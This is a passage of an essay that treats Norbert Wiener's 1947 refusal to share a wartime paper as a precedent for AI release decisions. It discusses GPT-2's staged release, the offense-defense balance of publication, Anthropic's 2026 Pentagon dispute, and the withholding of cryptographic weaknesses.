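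Wiener did better with Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers, one of the country's most powerful unions. They corresponded for some years, and Reuther was willing to publicise Wiener's ideas in the union's journals. Triclot adds that they considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change, but never did.

Managers also listened to Wiener, who spoke about the automatic factory to the Society for the Advancement of Management in the winter of 1949 and to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in December 1952. The second audience was much larger and, he thought, far more concerned about what would happen to the workers. People discussed how to retrain machine operators as repairmen, and some hard-boiled engineering administrators talked about leisure in a way that reminded him of William Morris. Wiener was proud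 of having helped to bring this about. His evidence was the change in mood between the two meetings, and he acknowledged that many other people had been working towards the same end.

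## The letter as a precedent in AI

Wiener soon gave up the idea of suppressing his results, but he kept refusing work he disapproved of. Writers on AI have mostly drawn on other parts of his legacy, especially his warnings about machines. AI researchers and companies that hold back their work rarely mention the letter.

### Who cites it

Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) applies the letter most directly to AI companies. The essay quotes the letter at length and presents Wiener's readiness to speak out as "a model for activism and ethical engagement". It then discusses Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, which had formed a partnership on the ethics of AI. Outsiders knew little about how the partnership worked, and the essay expresses confidence that this would not have satisfied Wiener. It calls for the companies to be more open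 about what they were developing, although in the letter Wiener was refusing to share a paper.

They also portray Wiener as more consistent than he was. They write that he refused to work on anything with potential uses in war, which is hard to reconcile with his Princeton lecture on prediction or the sale of his wartime report.

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, includes a scan of Wiener's letter in his course materials, so some computer science students read it there. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* connects Wiener with chatbots through mathematics. Wiener treated a message as a series of measurements over time, and a language model likewise predicts each word from the ones before it. The paper uses the letter as evidence of the mood after Hiroshima, when scientists could no longer justify weapons work as patriotism. It also suggests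 that the 1949 edition of Wiener's report helped draw public attention away from the bomb, which is hard to believe because few people without advanced mathematics could read the book.

Other writers on AI turn to Wiener's later work. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* on the dangers of automatic machines. Pessimists Archive calls Wiener the original AI doomer because of a lecture he gave in late 1959 and published the next year. In it he warned that people who cannot interfere with a fast machine should first make sure they have given it the goal they "really desire". This warning concerns building machines badly and doesn't address whether to publish.

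Wiener later refused a request that was closer to today's AI disputes than the one in his letter. In 1949 General Electric asked him to advise its managers on automation and teach the methods to its engineers. He declined because he expected automation to cause unemployment. He was willing to lecture managers on what automatic factories would do to workers, but not to help one company build them.

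### GPT-2 and its critics

Three recent cases are comparable to the letter. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2. In February 2026 its rival Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for two purposes. In December 2026 the two companies together withheld methods of attacking widely used cryptography.

| Case | Who refused | Whom they refused | What they withheld | Openly? |
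|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter, 1947 | One professor | A company researcher working on missiles | A wartime paper, and future work that militarists could misuse | Yes |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | The public, for some months | The larger versions of the model | Yes |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Anthropic | The US military | Claude, for two uses only | Yes |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The public, but not the US government | Methods and details | They announced the discovery but not its content |

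In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but kept back the weights of the larger versions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It released the model in steps, ending with the largest version that November.

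Shevlane and Dafoe (*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020) find that both sides of the debate over OpenAI's staged release borrowed their reasoning from computer security. OpenAI called the release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. On the other side, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway, and that defenders needed to study one.

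Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that these models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this made openness more important. He favoured release in both cases, so it is hard to see what evidence of danger would have changed his mind.

Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that OpenAI's caution was futile. They showed that two capable people could rebuild the model within months, but not that an ordinary spammer could. By publishing their copy, they also gave spammers access to a model they might not have been able to build themselves.

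OpenAI had a harder judgement to make than Wiener, who knew that the man requesting his paper was working on missiles. OpenAI had to guess what thousands of strangers would do, and most of the people it kept waiting were presumably harmless. In that respect, staged release resembles the letter's promise about future publications more than its refusal of one man's request.

### When publication helps attackers

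Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its users over the internet, so publicising the flaw tends to help defenders. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. More recently, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

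Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication by comparing what it adds to attackers' abilities with what it adds to defenders'. They ask whether each group would get the knowledge anyway and whether it could use that knowledge. For defenders, they also ask whether a good defence exists, how many people would work on one, and how difficult it would be to put in place. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

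Who gains from publication depends on which part of an AI project is published. A new idea helps strong researchers who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker researchers, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so research might still be worth publishing even if doing so harms security.

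Wiener's wartime report would have helped engineers who could build a device from his equations but could not have derived them. The aircraft company's researcher was probably one of them. An engineer who could not follow an integral equation would have gained nothing from the report, and Kolmogorov hardly needed it. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* quotes a note in which Wiener says that Kolmogorov had worked out the smallest error any predictor could achieve, while Wiener had found the rule that achieves it. Wiener put the coincidence down to timing, since the prediction problem was "the next thing on the agenda".

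But the man who asked Wiener for the report could also request it from the government, which is why Wiener called his protest "pro forma". Suppose the report would have saved the missile team six months, and the government would have rejected one such request in ten. Wiener's refusal would then have delayed the team by an average of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months, or about eighteen days. These figures are invented, but any plausible figures would give a short delay.

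Wiener refused the report to a man who could get it elsewhere. Withholding it would have made more difference to foreign engineers, who had no American office to apply to, but they could buy it from 1949, about three years after his refusal.

Wiener overlooked that the effect on defenders depends on the kind of weapon they face. His mathematics could help them shoot down a bomber, but not a rocket like the V-2.

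### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies write that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users from getting help with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

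Shevlane and Dafoe's questions give a strong case for this. Newer "post-quantum" standards already offer a defence, since they use different mathematics without these weaknesses, but moving to them takes a long time. The two companies had expected to need several years to move their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods today would help attackers immediately and most defenders only later.

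Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Cryptographers could learn from both, and neither affected any system in use, so attackers had little to gain.

In December the companies still revealed useful information by announcing that the weaknesses exist. As Wiener had pointed out about the atomic bomb, a rival who knows that something can be done has much less work to do. The companies presumably accepted this drawback because few organisations would hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why.

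Wiener refused to help a missile project and argued his case in public, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI went to the government and kept the details from the public. They did meet one of his conditions by helping to decide what to censor, since he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

His other worry, that scientists hand great power to the people they least trust, does apply here. The US government breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it might use the weaknesses against anyone who has not yet switched. The companies do not discuss this in their statement, though they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses and warn the people who depend on the old systems, but it does not settle whether one government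 should have the findings before everyone else.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about supplying a service rather than publishing a result. The company already provided Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term.

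Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February. He did not share Wiener's view of military work, and wrote that AI was vital for defending the United States and other democracies. He also wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

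His two exceptions were also narrower than Wiener's refusal. He objected to mass surveillance at home as incompatible with democratic values, but supported lawful intelligence work abroad. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but objected that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he had offered to help improve them. Wiener's main concern had been for foreign civilians. Someone who agreed with the letter would probably object to much of what Anthropic was willing to supply.

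Both men refused to take part in something without claiming a right to prevent it, and neither tried to stop the other side from going elsewhere. Wiener told his correspondent that he was free to ask the government for the paper. Amodei promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, Anthropic would help it move smoothly to another provider.

Anthropic faced far greater consequences for its refusal. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps the military and its contractors from using it. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

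Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in Northern California, ruled for the company. She found its designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her order permanently blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

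On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in a separate case under a 2018 law on procurement security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

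Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Fortune (2026) later put the number of signatures at nearly 900 and reported that employees of rival companies had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

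OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed the two limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But he was already negotiating with the Pentagon and announced a deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's, Hvylya reports, citing The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal. She was perhaps the closest to Wiener of anyone in the dispute, since she openly withdrew her own labour, though she gave up her job to do so and he kept his professorship.

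### If someone else will supply it

The Pentagon lost one supplier and gained another on the same day, a strong example for people who think refusal is pointless when others can do the work. If several companies offer models of similar quality, one company's refusal may change little except which company gets the contract. It may even make things worse, because the company with scruples leaves and takes its safeguards with it. Wiener reasoned similarly in 1948, when he decided that suppressing cybernetics would leave it to the worst engineers.

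This argument assumes that a supplier who stays keeps some control. Anthropic would have kept less than it wanted, because the Pentagon would only let it stay if it gave up the two limits. Wiener would have had no control over the missile even if he had sent the paper. People give up little by refusing when staying would bring them so little influence.

The better reply to replaceability is that other suppliers can refuse too. Suppose three companies could each meet a customer's demand, but all three would prefer that nobody did. Each may reason that refusing would achieve nothing because the other two will supply the customer anyway, and all three then supply something they think harmful. The Google and OpenAI employees saw this danger, writing in a passage quoted in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*, "That strategy only works if none of us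 know where the others stand." A company has to refuse publicly for the others to know where it stands.

Shevlane and Dafoe reach a similar view about publishing. They think researchers should disregard the fact that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a sensible way to choose a rule for a profession, but a less reliable guide for one person whose colleagues don't intend to follow the rule. If nine others publish a useful result, a researcher who withholds it gives up the credit without preventing anything.

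Even if every mathematician in America had refused to supply Wiener's paper, the aircraft company might still have obtained a copy from the government, which wanted missiles.

Biologists jointly refused to do some research in the 1970s. In 1972 Paul Berg had prepared to put genes from a virus with possible links to cancer into a common gut bacterium. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, helped to persuade him to stop in case the new strain escaped and infected people. Berg then called for a temporary halt to such research, and in 1975 about 140 experts met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines. They had an easier task than the AI companies, because the danger was an accident that nobody wanted and no customer was pressing them to do the experiment quickly.

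Another objection to a joint refusal is that if every leading AI company refused the same military use, they could prevent an elected government from doing something the law allows. This objection hardly applied to Wiener. The majority in the Washington case wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks, and one professor who withholds a paper the government already owns does not interfere with that. On surveillance, Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with what AI can do, and he gave the example of officials buying records of Americans' movements without a warrant. That is a fair reason for a company to hold out while Congress considers the question, but a weaker one for companies to keep refusing together if Congress decides against them.
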